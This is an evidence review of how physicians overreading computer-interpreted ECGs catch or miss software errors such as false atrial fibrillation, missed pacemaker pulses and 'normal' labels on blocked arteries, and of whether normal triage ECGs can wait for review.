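How much the missing clinical information matters seems to depend on the diagnosis. In *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, senior students and residents scored only 3 points higher on rhythm problems when they had a short case description. All groups improved on ECGs with abnormal wave shapes, the category that includes many signs of a heart attack. In *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 19 doctors in Tianjin read 50 difficult ECGs without clinical information, then again two weeks later with it. Accuracy rose from 30.2% to 36.2%, though some of the improvement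 may be due to practice. The improvement was statistically significant for ischemia and heart attacks but not for rhythm problems.

Knowing the patient is therefore more likely to help a doctor reject a false reading of a heart attack than one of atrial fibrillation. But Guo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a misleading history made doctors less accurate. A complaint of palpitations, for instance, makes a false reading of atrial fibrillation more believable.

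Wrong readings affected doctors even in the experiments that provided clinical information. The Minneapolis doctors had descriptions based on real patients but still agreed more often with the computer's mistakes. Southern and Arnsten's residents heard about the patient before they saw the ECG, yet the false statement tripled the share who recommended a procedure.

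## Does expertise protect a reader from the computer's mistakes?

Cardiologists read ECGs better than most other doctors, but they don't always correct more of the computer's mistakes. On one set of false readings of atrial fibrillation, overreading cardiologists corrected 72%, while doctors from other fields who had ordered the ECG corrected 71%. Cardiologists who had ordered the ECG themselves corrected 94%.

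There is good evidence that experts make fewer errors than non-experts when reading alone, and weaker evidence that they are harder to mislead with a wrong suggestion. There is almost no evidence on whether cardiologists catch more errors than other doctors when they overread.

### How well do experts read without the computer?

*Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations* (Cook and colleagues, 2020) pooled 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants. According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary, accuracy was 42% among medical students, 56% among residents, 69% among practicing physicians and 75% among cardiologists and cardiology fellows. On these figures, even specialists misread about one test ECG in four.

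*How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?* (Clay Smith, 2020) reports that before training, cardiologists scored only 6 percentage points higher than other practicing physicians at reading ECGs. Both groups gained more than that from training, after which cardiologists reached 88% accuracy and the other physicians 81%. Smith also notes weaknesses in the underlying tests. Most researchers wrote their own, usually with about ten questions, so a single answer could change a doctor's score by about 10 points. Different studies also used different ECGs. If researchers gave cardiologists harder ones, the pooled figures understate their lead.

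The gaps are wider when experts and novices read the same ECGs. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* includes a study in which experts scored 93.3%, third-year residents 84.4% and first-year residents 73.3%. In three other studies it covers, experts outscored medical students by 30 to 46 points.

But a hospital choosing its overreaders has to compare cardiologists with other qualified doctors, and how much their accuracy differs depends on the ECG. In *Physician interpretation of electrocardiographic artifact that mimics ventricular tachycardia*, Knight and colleagues (2001) showed 766 physicians a monitor tracing on which interference looked like a dangerous fast rhythm. Of the internists, 94% failed to recognize the interference, compared with 58% of cardiologists and 38% of electrophysiologists.

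Specialists showed no such advantage on suspected heart attacks. In *Physician accuracy in interpreting potential ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction electrocardiograms* (2013), 124 emergency physicians and cardiologists read 36 ECGs that had all led to a suspected diagnosis of STEMI. The researchers checked the doctors' answers against later imaging of the patients' arteries. The doctors detected 65% of the true cases and correctly ruled out STEMI in 79% of the others. There was no significant difference between specialties after adjustment for experience. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog describes a newer comparison on difficult heart-attack ECGs, in which emergency physicians and cardiologists both scored 66%. The blog has ties to an AI model tested alongside the doctors, but that gives it no obvious reason to favor either group.

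Years of practice made only a small difference in the STEMI study. Each additional five years since medical school raised the odds of a correct answer by 6%. At that rate, a doctor who starts out right 70% of the time would be right about 77% of the time after 30 years.

Reading ECGs regularly seems to matter more than clinical experience. Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues analyzed the scores of 1,206 people on 30 ECGs in *Predictors of ECG Interpretation Proficiency in Healthcare Professionals* (2023). After adjustment for other factors, those who read more than ten ECGs a week scored 9.9 points higher than the rest. Being a physician was associated with a score 9.0 points higher, and having more than five hours of training with one 5.7 points higher, while clinical experience did not predict the score. All the factors together explained only 18.7% of the variation, so a hospital can't infer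 much about a particular doctor's skill from them.

More accurate readers also do not always make fewer harmful decisions. In the survey by Knight and colleagues, electrophysiologists mistook the interference for a dangerous rhythm less often than cardiologists did, but those who made the mistake were more likely to recommend an invasive procedure (156 of 181, compared with 67 of 126 cardiologists). As a result, about 32% of all the electrophysiologists surveyed and 30% of all the cardiologists made the mistake and recommended a procedure.

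### Are experts harder to mislead?

Experts may agree with a wrong computer reading less often than novices do without being any better at resisting it, because they would have made fewer of the same mistakes unaided. To measure resistance, researchers have to compare how many errors each group makes with the computer that it would not have made unaided.

The Brno experiment with 30 junior doctors comes close to testing this. The cardiology fellows accepted 30.7% of the wrong suggestions and the other fellows 42.3% (p = 0.13). With only 15 doctors in each group, the cardiology fellows' true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 points lower than the other group's to 3 points higher. The cardiology fellows also read better without suggestions, so some or all of the gap could come from wrong answers the doctors would have given anyway.

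Novotny and colleagues report that suggestions changed the scores of non-cardiology fellows more than those of cardiology fellows. This fits the idea that weaker readers rely more on suggestions. But the two groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so the weaker readers also had more to gain from relying on it.

Neither group was very experienced, with the cardiology fellows averaging 36 months and the others 28. The researchers could not recruit senior specialists for a similar test. The cardiology fellows were more confident than the others, even when their answers were dangerously wrong.

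Studies by Brailer et al. and Milliken et al. tested more experienced readers, but their published averages don't show how often a wrong printout misled those readers.

In *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation*, Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999) tested whether a misleading patient history affects experts less than novices. They gave ten ECGs to 15 university cardiologists, 15 internal medicine residents and 30 final-year medical students. Each ECG came with a history that suggested the right diagnosis, a history that suggested the most plausible wrong diagnosis, or no history. Compared with no history, a misleading one reduced accuracy by 5% among cardiologists, 25% among residents and 19% among students.

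This apparent protection rests on a small number of readings. If the three kinds of history were equally common, the 15 cardiologists made about 50 readings with a misleading history, and the 5% loss amounts to two or three of them. The residents lost about 12 out of 50. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. The students also lost less than the more experienced residents, so the effect did not shrink steadily with training.

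A larger study found no protection. Cruz, Edwards and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of clinical history on accuracy of electrocardiograph interpretation among doctors*, tested 132 emergency doctors at four Sydney hospitals on 30 ECGs, with the same three kinds of history. A misleading history lowered scores by 34%, and the effect did not differ significantly between senior and junior doctors (p = 0.21). The researchers therefore fitted a model that applies the same percentage to both groups, which gives these average scores out of 10:

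| History supplied | Senior doctors | Junior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the right diagnosis | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| None | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Suggests a wrong diagnosis | 4.1 | 2.7 |

Senior doctors given a misleading history did only as well as junior doctors given no history. They still outscored junior doctors given the same misleading history, because they started from a higher level. Cruz and colleagues point out that most of their senior doctors were registrars, who are still in specialist training, so fully qualified specialists might have done better.

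A misleading history also differs from a wrong printout. The history is separate evidence about the patient, and a doctor is usually right to give it some weight. The software reads the same tracing that the doctor can see, so the doctor can check its reading directly. Cardiologists who make that check might resist a wrong printout better than a misleading history. However, Fischer (2023) reports in *New research highlights the risk of automation bias in radiology* that wrong AI labels on mammograms misled even experienced radiologists.

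### Cardiologists at the bedside and in the overreading role

The 72%, 71% and 94% figures come from a comparison in *Accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation by cardiologists in the setting of incorrect computer analysis* (Anh, Krishnan and Bogun, 2006). It used the 442 ECGs that software had falsely labeled as atrial fibrillation in the 2004 study by Bogun and colleagues. The table gives the correction rate for each kind of reader.

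| Reader | Had ordered the ECG | Was overreading it |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 94% | 72% |
| Other doctor | 71% | Not measured |

The bottom right cell is empty because the overreaders were all cardiologists, so the study does not show that specialist training is useless in an overread. At the bedside, cardiologists corrected 23 percentage points more of the computer's mistakes than other doctors did. If they had the same advantage as overreaders, other doctors doing the overread would correct only 49%. A hospital that replaced its cardiologists with non-specialist overreaders could leave many more mistakes uncorrected.

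The 94% is probably based on fewer patients than the other two figures. In the 2004 study, ordering doctors of all kinds corrected the error in 76% of 382 patients. For rates of 94% and 71% to average 76%, cardiologists must have ordered the ECG for about 22% of the patients, or roughly 80, and missed the error in about five. These numbers are estimates, because the later study may have counted ECGs instead of patients. Even with 80 patients, the 22-point gap between cardiologists in the two roles is too large to attribute to chance.

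### Does knowing the patient explain the gap?

Anh and colleagues attribute the ordering cardiologists' success to their knowledge of the patient. This is plausible, because a doctor who has felt a steady pulse or seen a normal rhythm on the bedside monitor has a reason to doubt a computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. But the other ordering doctors also knew their patients and corrected only 71%, so this knowledge cannot be enough on its own. It may mainly help doctors who can already read the tracing well.

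The experiments with patient histories give some idea of how much such knowledge helps. In the study by Hatala and colleagues, a history suggesting the right diagnosis improved accuracy by 4% to 12%. In Sydney it raised senior doctors' scores from 6.3 to 8.9 out of 10. That is equivalent to 26 points out of 100, which would be more than enough to explain the gap between 72% and 94%. But the Sydney researchers wrote those histories to point toward the answer, and real patients' histories are often less helpful.

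The benefit also depends on the diagnosis. In *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, a short case description raised the share of residents who recognized high blood potassium from 54% to 83%, but their average score on rhythm problems rose by only 3 points. Recognition of atrial fibrillation with a fast heartbeat was an exception, rising from 56% to 76%. But those ECGs did show atrial fibrillation, and the accompanying text described typical cases. An overreader checking a false computer reading of atrial fibrillation needs information that points away from that diagnosis. All participants first read the ECGs without the descriptions, so practice may account for some of the gains.

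Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents’ Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 52 Dutch cardiology residents 12 ambiguous cases of chest pain. One group saw the ECG first and the other saw the history first, and residents gave a diagnosis after each piece of information. They scored 0.49 out of 1 after seeing only the ECG and 0.73 after seeing only the history. Once both groups had seen everything, they scored 0.74 and 0.75.

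An overreading cardiologist who knows nothing about the patient is like the residents who had only the ECG. But Tio and colleagues scored the residents on the cause of the chest pain, which an ECG often cannot settle. Doctors diagnose atrial fibrillation from the ECG itself, so not knowing the patient probably reduces their accuracy less for that diagnosis.

Of these experiments, the one by Guo and colleagues in Tianjin casts the most doubt on whether giving cardiologists more information helps them. When the five cardiologists received clinical details, their accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 14 trainees improved significantly, from 24.3% to 30.9%. The cardiologists also changed more right answers to wrong ones, an average of 7.2 each compared with 4.0 among the trainees, a result the researchers call surprising.

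But the cardiologists had more right answers to lose. They started with about 23 out of 50 and the trainees with about 12, so both groups changed roughly a third of their right answers to wrong ones. The cardiologists also corrected about 35% of their wrong answers, compared with 18% for the trainees. They therefore seem to have used the information at least as well as the trainees did, although five cardiologists are too few to be sure, and some answers would have changed on a second reading anyway.

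Together, these experiments make it likely that knowing the patient explains part of the 22-point gap. A written history alone probably doesn't explain all of it, because histories helped little with most rhythm problems. Doctors at the bedside can also examine the patient or record another ECG.

### Other explanations

Doctors who order ECGs are responsible for treatment, so a cardiologist about to prescribe a blood thinner has a strong reason to check the rhythm, while an overreader may assume that somebody else already has. The non-cardiologists who ordered ECGs also had this responsibility, just as they also knew the patient, so responsibility could explain the gap only in combination with skill. Researchers could separate the effects of responsibility and knowledge by giving cardiologists the same ECGs and histories but asking only half of them to decide on treatment.

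Overreaders may also spend less time on each ECG. The correction rates alone cannot show whether they do, but hospitals could check this if their archives record when a doctor opens and signs each report. The effect of reading time is hard to separate from the effect of knowing the patient. The Dutch residents who already knew the history spent 40 seconds on each ECG, while those who saw the ECG first spent 64 seconds, and their final diagnoses were equally accurate. An overreader without a history may therefore need more time than the ordering doctor to do equally well.

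Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, since cardiologists who overread see many ECGs and people who read more tend to score higher. But Kashou and colleagues, who found that link, compared people who read more than ten ECGs a week with people who read fewer. We can infer little from their result about a cardiologist with a long queue, who may be both well practiced and tired.

Cardiologists at the bedside read only the ECGs they had ordered, and the errors on these may have been easier to see. If that explains the whole gap, overreaders would also have corrected 94% of the errors on these ECGs. To average 72% overall, they must then have corrected only about 66% of the errors on the rest, while the non-specialists who had ordered those ECGs corrected 71%. Easier cases could therefore explain the whole gap only if cardiologists did worse than non-specialists on the remaining ECGs, despite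 their training.

The researchers may also have used different evidence for the two roles. A signed report shows whether an overreader changed the diagnosis, but the 2004 study may have credited some ordering doctors with corrections they never made. If that happened often, the true correction rates for ordering doctors were below 94% and 71%. The gap between cardiologists in the two roles would then be smaller, and overreading cardiologists would have a higher correction rate than the non-specialists at the bedside.

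### Do more experienced overreaders change more?

At Cedars-Sinai, physicians with less than 15 years' experience edited 24.7% of computer readings, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years and 28.4% for those with more than 36. Chiu and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may scrutinize the software more closely or feel more confident about overriding it. But the most experienced group's rate was only 3.7 percentage points higher than the least experienced group's, and far lower than the rate for those with 16 to 23 years.

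A few busy doctors could have produced this pattern. If two of the hospital's eight busiest readers read half of the middle group's ECGs and edited 55% of those reports, while the rest of the group edited 28%, the group's rate would be 41.5%. Doctors who did most of their reading in the early years also used older software, whose readings physicians edited more often.

The edit rates also do not show which group left fewer errors in the reports it signed, since a doctor with 20 years' experience may simply rewrite more sentences than a younger colleague.

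## Which computer errors do overreaders miss?

The evidence that overreaders miss computer errors is strongest for false readings of atrial fibrillation, because researchers have followed these from the printout to the doctor's conclusion. Weaker evidence suggests that doctors also miss heart attacks that the software labels normal, and long QT intervals that it measures but does not flag. For atrial flutter, pacemakers and old heart attacks, researchers know roughly how often some programs are wrong, but not how often overreaders notice.

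### What the programs get wrong

Programs are much better at recognizing a normal rhythm than an abnormal one. McLaren (2022), a Toronto emergency physician, cites a study in which the software correctly identified 95% of sinus rhythms but only 53.5% of other rhythms.

At NewYork-Presbyterian, Poon, Okin and Kligfield (2005) found that cardiologists revised the rhythm statement on 13.2% of 4,297 consecutive ECGs. Patients with pacemakers accounted for 8% of the ECGs but nearly half of the revisions. Among patients without pacemakers, the revision rate was 7.8%. The software also labeled 10% of abnormal rhythms as normal.

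These are the errors that cardiologists noticed. One cardiologist checked each reading, and a second looked only at the readings the first had disputed. If the first accepted a wrong reading, the study counted it as correct. The true error rate was therefore probably higher, and the study cannot show how many errors the cardiologists missed.

For *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, two cardiologists in Wrocław checked ECGs from 526 patients without seeing the computer readings. The software misread 208, and the researchers sorted the errors on 193 of these by type. The abstract gives each type as a percentage of the 193, so its 22.3% for unrecognized ischemia is the share of those ECGs with that error, not the share of ischemia cases the software missed. The abstract also gives 28% for false rhythm statements, but the full results give 21.2%. The table shows the counts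 as a share of all 526 patients. The true shares may be slightly higher, because 15 misread ECGs are missing from the breakdown.

| Type of finding | False statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ischemia and heart attack | 31 (5.9%) | 43 (8.2%) |
| Conduction | 42 (8.0%) | 28 (5.3%) |
| Rhythm, including pacemakers | 41 (7.8%) | 33 (6.3%) |
| Thickened or enlarged chambers | 4 (0.8%) | 18 (3.4%) |
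| Other | 4 (0.8%) | 3 (0.6%) |

The software omitted about as many findings as it invented. Most studies of correction rates cover only the false statements.

The Wrocław researchers also cite an earlier study, by Guglin and Thatai (2006), in which the software misread 206 of 2,072 ECGs (9.9%). The gap between 9.9% and 39.5% is too large to be due to chance. The studies used different software and patients, and may have differed in how serious a mistake had to be to count.

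Neural networks make fewer errors than conventional programs, mainly because they make fewer false statements. *A deep neural network learning algorithm outperforms a conventional algorithm* (Smith, Walsh and colleagues, 2019) compared one of each on emergency department ECGs. The network got 72.0% of the ECGs completely right, and the conventional program got 59.8%. When the network reported an abnormality, it was correct 74.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the conventional program. But both missed about three in ten of the abnormalities present. Overreaders at a hospital that switched to this network would therefore have fewer false statements to delete but almost as many omissions to find.

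Later networks have matched experienced doctors on test sets. The review *Artificial intelligence-powered advancements in atrial fibrillation diagnostics* describes a network that diagnosed 80% of 828 ECGs correctly, while physicians with more than 12 years' experience averaged 75%. In *Decoding 2.3 million ECGs*, a network scored 0.948 and the better of two senior cardiologists scored 0.945 on a scale that penalizes both false and missed findings.

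### False atrial fibrillation

Software can falsely report atrial fibrillation when early beats make a normal rhythm irregular and it misses the P waves, either because they are small or because interference from the patient's movement obscures them.

The same features can mislead a doctor who glances at the tracing to check the printed diagnosis, because the irregular rhythm seems to confirm it. The doctor has to find P waves to reject the diagnosis. McLaren recommends looking for them in leads II and V1, where they are easiest to see.

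In the four field studies, overreaders left between 8% and 47% of the computer's errors uncorrected. The atrial fibrillation study by Smith and colleagues suggests that many of these errors were visible on the tracing. On the ECGs that the conventional program got wrong, the physicians were right 62% of the time and the neural network 90%. The sample favored the network, because it could include a case of atrial fibrillation that the conventional program had missed only if the network had reported it. A pattern that a network can detect may also be hard for a doctor to see, so this result does not show that the printout caused the physicians' mistakes.

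### Atrial flutter

In atrial flutter, an electrical impulse circles the atria at a fast, steady rate and produces sawtooth waves instead of P waves. Often only every second impulse reaches the ventricles, so the heartbeat is fast but regular. One flutter wave may then fall just before each QRS complex, where a P wave would be, while the QRS complex or T wave hides the next. The software prints "sinus tachycardia", a normal rhythm at a fast rate.

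Software can misread atrial flutter as sinus rhythm, and a doctor can easily agree because the beats are regular and each seems to have a P wave. Flutter waves can also distort the ST segment and mimic ischemia. McLaren shows an ECG from a 75-year-old who had weakness and needed a pacemaker, on which the software read slow flutter as a slow sinus rhythm with ischemia.

The computer also often reports flutter falsely. In a study of Swedish primary care, a third of its flutter diagnoses were wrong. But the study reported one correction rate for both rhythms, so we don't know whether doctors are better or worse at catching errors about flutter.

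### Missed pacemaker pulses

A pacemaker's pulse appears on an ECG as a thin vertical spike before the beat it triggers. Modern pacemakers use pulses so small and brief that software can fail to detect them. In 2005, the software misread the rhythm of 258 (75%) of the 343 paced patients at NewYork-Presbyterian. Kligfield said the software sometimes detected the pulse and still got the rhythm wrong.

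When the software misses a pacemaker spike, it can make several false statements about the same ECG. A beat triggered in the right ventricle spreads slowly through the heart muscle, which widens the QRS complex and makes it look much like a left bundle branch block. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* includes the case of a 69-year-old man whose paced rhythm the software reported as a left bundle branch block with a suspected abnormal atrial rhythm.

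An overreader who misses the pacemaker spike will see a wide QRS complex that fits the computer's printed diagnosis. The ordering doctor may know about the patient's pacemaker or be able to feel it under the skin, but the overreader may have only the tracing.

Doctors correct many of these errors. They revised all 258 readings in the 2005 study, and at Cedars-Sinai they often added pacemaker statements to reports. Nobody knows how many they miss, because no one has compared signed reports with a list of patients known to have pacemakers. The 75% error rate is out of date, since the manufacturer has improved its detection of weak pulses. Newer methods still have trouble with pacemakers. A small network in *Standard Poster Abstracts for the 17th Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society*, trained on only 540 ECGs, found 79% of paced rhythms.

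### A long QT interval that the software does not mention

Garg and Lehmann (2013) called it "diagnosis suppression" when a widely used program prints a prolonged QTc value (the QT interval corrected for heart rate) but does not list long QTc as a diagnosis.

Alqarawi and Allwaim found that the software left out the diagnosis on about three-quarters of the Riyadh ECGs with a long automated QTc. They calculated this from 53 ECGs, but their results list 78 with a long automated QTc and 53 that were false alarms, so the figure is uncertain. False alarms made up 74% of the ECGs without the printed diagnosis and 69% of those with it. The software therefore seems to have withheld true and false findings about equally, when leaving out the diagnosis would be useful if it mainly removed false alarms.

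The automated QT measurement can be wrong because the end of the T wave is often hard to locate, especially when a small extra wave, the U wave, follows it. McLaren describes two ECGs taken 30 seconds apart from the same patient, with automated QTc values of 616 and 493 milliseconds. The software had included a U wave in the longer measurement. Software can also make the interval far too short. Tran, Brunnquell and colleagues (2019), in *Man versus machine*, report a woman with anorexia whose QTc was 485 milliseconds when measured by the software and 657 when measured by doctors.

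A doctor who checks only the printed diagnoses has no prompt to look at the QT interval. In a British study described in *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development*, 22 of 4,133 patients had a QTc above 500 milliseconds before starting a drug that can lengthen it further, but doctors identified only two of them beforehand. The review does not report what the software had printed on those 22 ECGs, so this is evidence that doctors miss long QT intervals, but not that they miss them because the software left out the diagnosis.

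These omissions could matter. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, 19% of Mayo Clinic patients with a very long QTc and no other ECG explanation for it died during an average follow-up of about seven months, compared with 5% of patients without a long QTc. The illnesses and drugs that lengthened the interval probably account for some of that difference.

### False old heart attacks

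A heart attack can leave a scar that doesn't conduct electricity. On an ECG, the scar may appear as a Q wave, a downward deflection at the start of the QRS complex, or as a loss of the upward deflection that normally follows. A misplaced chest electrode or a conduction problem can produce a similar pattern. Conventional software applies its criteria to the shape without using the patient's history or earlier ECGs.

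An overreader may leave in a computer's statement that the patient had an old heart attack because a single ECG can rarely disprove it. The patient might have had a heart attack without noticing, and deleting a true finding could seem riskier than keeping a doubtful one. An old heart attack also needs no emergency treatment, so nobody urgently needs to settle the question.

In the study by Guglin and Thatai, the software missed four old heart attacks and misinterpreted nine others, a total of 13 errors in 2,072 ECGs. At Cedars-Sinai, doctors deleted far more statements about ischemia and heart attacks than they added, so they do not accept such statements automatically. But no study has checked the statements they left in, and the share of false diagnoses of old heart attacks that overreaders miss is unknown.

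### Heart attacks that do not meet the standard criteria

A heart attack meets the criteria for a STEMI only if the ST segment rises by a set number of millimeters in neighboring leads. In a study of ambulance ECGs summarized by NEJM Clinician, software flagged only 58 of 100 patients with a STEMI. The same software raised no false alarms among 100 patients without one, according to *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Iftikhar, Bond and colleagues, 2021).

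An artery can also be blocked without the ST segment rising far enough to meet the criteria. Some emergency physicians call any heart attack caused by a blocked artery an occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), whether or not it meets the criteria. The signs can be subtle, such as T waves too broad and tall for the QRS complex before them, a slight rise in the ST segment, or an ST dip in the leads on the opposite side of the heart. A blockage affecting the back of the heart may show up only as an ST dip in the front chest leads.

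*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* (2025) examined 42 patients with an OMI who had at least one ECG that conventional software had labeled "normal" or "otherwise normal." Of these 57 ECGs, 81% showed a slight ST rise, 72% had abnormally large T waves, and four met the STEMI criteria. A neural network trained to detect blocked arteries identified 72% of the 57 as OMI.

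The study included a patient only if Stephen Smith, an emergency physician who has campaigned for the OMI approach, had recognized the heart attack on at least one of the patient's ECGs. It therefore left out heart attacks he could not see. It also included no patients without heart attacks, so it could not measure how often the network would raise a false alarm.

A cardiologist who relies on the STEMI criteria will tend to miss the same heart attacks as the software, so hiding the computer reading would not prevent these errors. Preventing them would require a doctor or program that looks for other signs.

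The best evidence on how often doctors catch these errors comes from two Toronto emergency departments. McLaren's *Four patients with chest pain and 'normal' ECG* describes a study of 394 patients who had emergency treatment for a blocked artery between 2016 and 2022. The software had labeled the first ECG normal or otherwise normal in 16 of them (4.1%). Emergency physicians recognized six of the 16 immediately, and these patients reached the catheterization laboratory, where doctors reopen arteries, in an average of 80 minutes, compared with 238 minutes for the other ten. The six may have had clearer ECGs or more severe symptoms, so recognizing the ECG may not explain the whole difference.

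Overreading cardiologists missed some of the same heart attacks. McLaren presents four of the 16 cases in detail. In two of them, the cardiologist signed the first ECG as normal or otherwise normal, and one of those patients had a completely blocked artery at the front of the heart. McLaren chose the four cases as teaching examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often cardiologists miss heart attacks.

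### Are omissions harder to catch than false statements?

An omission is harder for the doctor to catch than a false statement, because nothing prompts the doctor to check for the missing finding. A wrong "normal" label may be even harder to catch, because it implies there is nothing to find.

Some computer readings contain both kinds of error. In the Wrocław study, 111 of the 193 classified ECGs had a false finding and 112 had a missed one, so about 30 had both. When software reports a paced rhythm as a bundle branch block, for instance, the doctor has to delete the block and add the paced rhythm. A doctor who notices only that the block looks doubtful still misses the pacemaker.

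There is little direct evidence that doctors miss a computer's omissions more often than its other errors. In the study by Bae and colleagues, doctors caught most of the atrial fibrillation that the computer missed, but a fast heartbeat may have prompted them to look more closely. A silent problem, such as a long QT interval, would not give them that prompt.

Iftikhar and colleagues compared computer readings with those of specialist nurses in Northern Ireland, who decided by telephone whether to accept patients for emergency treatment of a blocked artery. The records covered 1,464 patients whom the hospital had declined. The nurses disagreed with 380 of the 722 computer readings that suggested a heart attack (53%) and with 292 of the 742 that did not (39%). Leaving out accepted patients would inflate the 53%, because the hospital was more likely to accept a patient when the nurse and the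 computer both saw a heart attack. The gap therefore may not mean that people challenge a computer more readily when it reports a heart attack than when it doesn't.

In *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL*, 191 doctors read a case description and one ECG that the software had labeled normal. The T wave in one lead was upside down, which can be a sign of a narrowed coronary artery, but 143 of the doctors (74.9%) did not mention it.

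This survey cannot show that the label misled anyone, because no group of doctors read the same ECG without it. Perhaps 75% would have missed the inverted T wave anyway. Some may have seen it and thought it unimportant, since the same change appears in an estimated 10% to 20% of healthy people in one population.

### Does a "normal" ECG need immediate review?

Emergency departments record ECGs from many patients during triage, when staff decide who needs to be seen first. American guidelines call for a doctor to check the ECG of a patient with chest pain within ten minutes, which usually means interrupting a doctor who is treating another patient. *A prospective analysis of time to screen protocol ECGs* (2021) reports that software labels about 40% of these ECGs "normal" or "otherwise normal". If those could wait, doctors would face far fewer interruptions.

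*Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms* (Hughes, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) concluded that it may be safe to let triage ECGs wait for a human overread when the computer reads them as normal. Three larger studies reached similar conclusions: *Emergent cardiac outcomes in patients with normal electrocardiograms in the emergency department* (2022), *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG*, and *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, 2024).

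| Study | ECGs labeled normal | Cardiologist disagreed | Urgent problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 | 13 | 1, according to one of two reviewers |
| *Emergent cardiac outcomes* | 989 | 184 | No catheterization within four hours; two later heart procedures |
| *Validity* | 2,275, including "otherwise normal" | 74 | No heart attack or other acute coronary syndrome |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | 14 | 3 patients, two of them sent urgently for catheterization |

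Other emergency physicians disagree. Litell, Meyers and Smith (2019) argued that doctors should see every triage ECG, including those labeled normal. A criticism on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog was that 222 ECGs were far too few to establish safety. In a British pilot study, *Can an ECG performed during emergency department triage and interpreted as normal* (Tabner, Jones and colleagues, 2021), two emergency physicians reviewed 40 "normal" ECGs from patients without chest pain. At least one wanted to change the patient's triage care in 48% of cases, but both did in only 13%. Their agreement was barely better than chance, and the study did not follow the patients, so it is weak evidence that the ECGs were dangerous.

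A more serious objection, which McLaren makes in *Chest pain and computer 'normal' ECG*, is that researchers should judge a computer's "normal" label by what happened to the patient, not by whether a cardiologist agreed with it. One patient in the study by Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues was a 68-year-old woman with chest pain. The software called her ECG normal and the cardiologist agreed, so the computer reading counts as correct if agreement is the standard. But after her blood tests came back positive, doctors sent her for emergency catheterization, and her final diagnosis was a STEMI.

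This objection applies less to the studies' results on treatment and diagnosis, which do not depend on the cardiologist's reading. Those results are also compatible with the Toronto study, because the triage studies measured how many of the patients labeled "normal" had an emergency, while McLaren's team measured how many emergency patients had received that label.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 triage patients have a blocked artery needing emergency treatment. If the software labels 4.1% of their ECGs normal, as in Toronto, it misses about four of these patients. It labels about 4,000 of the 10,000 ECGs normal, so roughly one "normal" ECG in 1,000 belongs to a patient with a blocked artery. At that rate, a study of 222 "normal" ECGs would have an 80% chance of including no such patient, and even a study of 2,275 would have a 10% chance. The true rate may be higher because the Toronto study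 left out blocked arteries that doctors had not treated as a STEMI.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether finding these few patients is worth the interruptions. If doctors recognize six in 16, as in Toronto, they would need to look at about 2,700 "normal" ECGs to treat one patient with a blocked artery sooner, perhaps by two and a half hours. Ken Grauer, commenting on McLaren's post, estimates that a trained doctor can recognize most such heart attacks in less than five seconds. At five seconds each, 2,700 ECGs would take just under four hours to read, although each interruption takes more time than the reading itself.

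None of the four triage studies tested what happens when doctors wait. In *Validity*, for example, an emergency physician saw every ECG immediately, as usual. Better software may make the choice easier. In *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks*, a neural network sorted ECGs from 1,061 hospital patients by urgency and missed none that required a change in care or a referral to a cardiologist. But these patients were in non-cardiology departments, and the sample was too small to rule out a miss rate of one in 1,000.

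### How strong is the evidence for each error?

The table ranks the six errors by the strength of the evidence that doctors miss them. "Machine only" means researchers have measured the software's error rate but not the share of those errors that remain after review.

| Rank | Error | Software's error rate | Evidence that doctors miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False atrial fibrillation | 7% of such readings in Swedish primary care; 35% of patients in an older hospital study | Strong: four field studies, with 8% to 47% of errors uncorrected |
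| 2 | Blocked artery labeled normal | 4.1% of patients treated as a STEMI | Moderate: not recognized immediately in 10 of 16 patients; some signed as normal by cardiologists |
| 3 | Long QT not stated | About three-quarters of long automated measurements | Weak: doctors identified 2 of 22 patients, but the printouts are unknown |
| 4 | Atrial flutter | 34% of such readings false in Swedish primary care | Machine only, apart from a few cases and a correction rate combined with atrial fibrillation |
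| 5 | Missed pacemaker pulses | 75% of paced patients in 2005 | Machine only |
| 6 | False old heart attack | Fewer than 1% of ECGs in the 2006 study | Machine only |

Doctors may also often miss the errors near the bottom of this table. False atrial fibrillation ranks first partly because researchers can find it more easily than the others. To find missed pacemakers or unstated long QT intervals, they would have to start from device records or the stored measurements and then check what the doctor signed.

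## Why do readers agree with a wrong machine?

A doctor may sign a wrong computer reading because the printed diagnosis weakened their own check of the tracing. There is good evidence that this happens, though little of it comes from ECGs. A doctor may also study the tracing, disagree with the printout, and sign it anyway because the software is usually right. This can be a sensible decision, and more so as software improves.

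### Seeing the answer first

An overreader can see the printed diagnosis before examining the tracing. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, could then affect where the overreader looks. For instance, an overreader who reads "atrial fibrillation" may notice the uneven beats that support it and not search for the small P waves that would rule it out.

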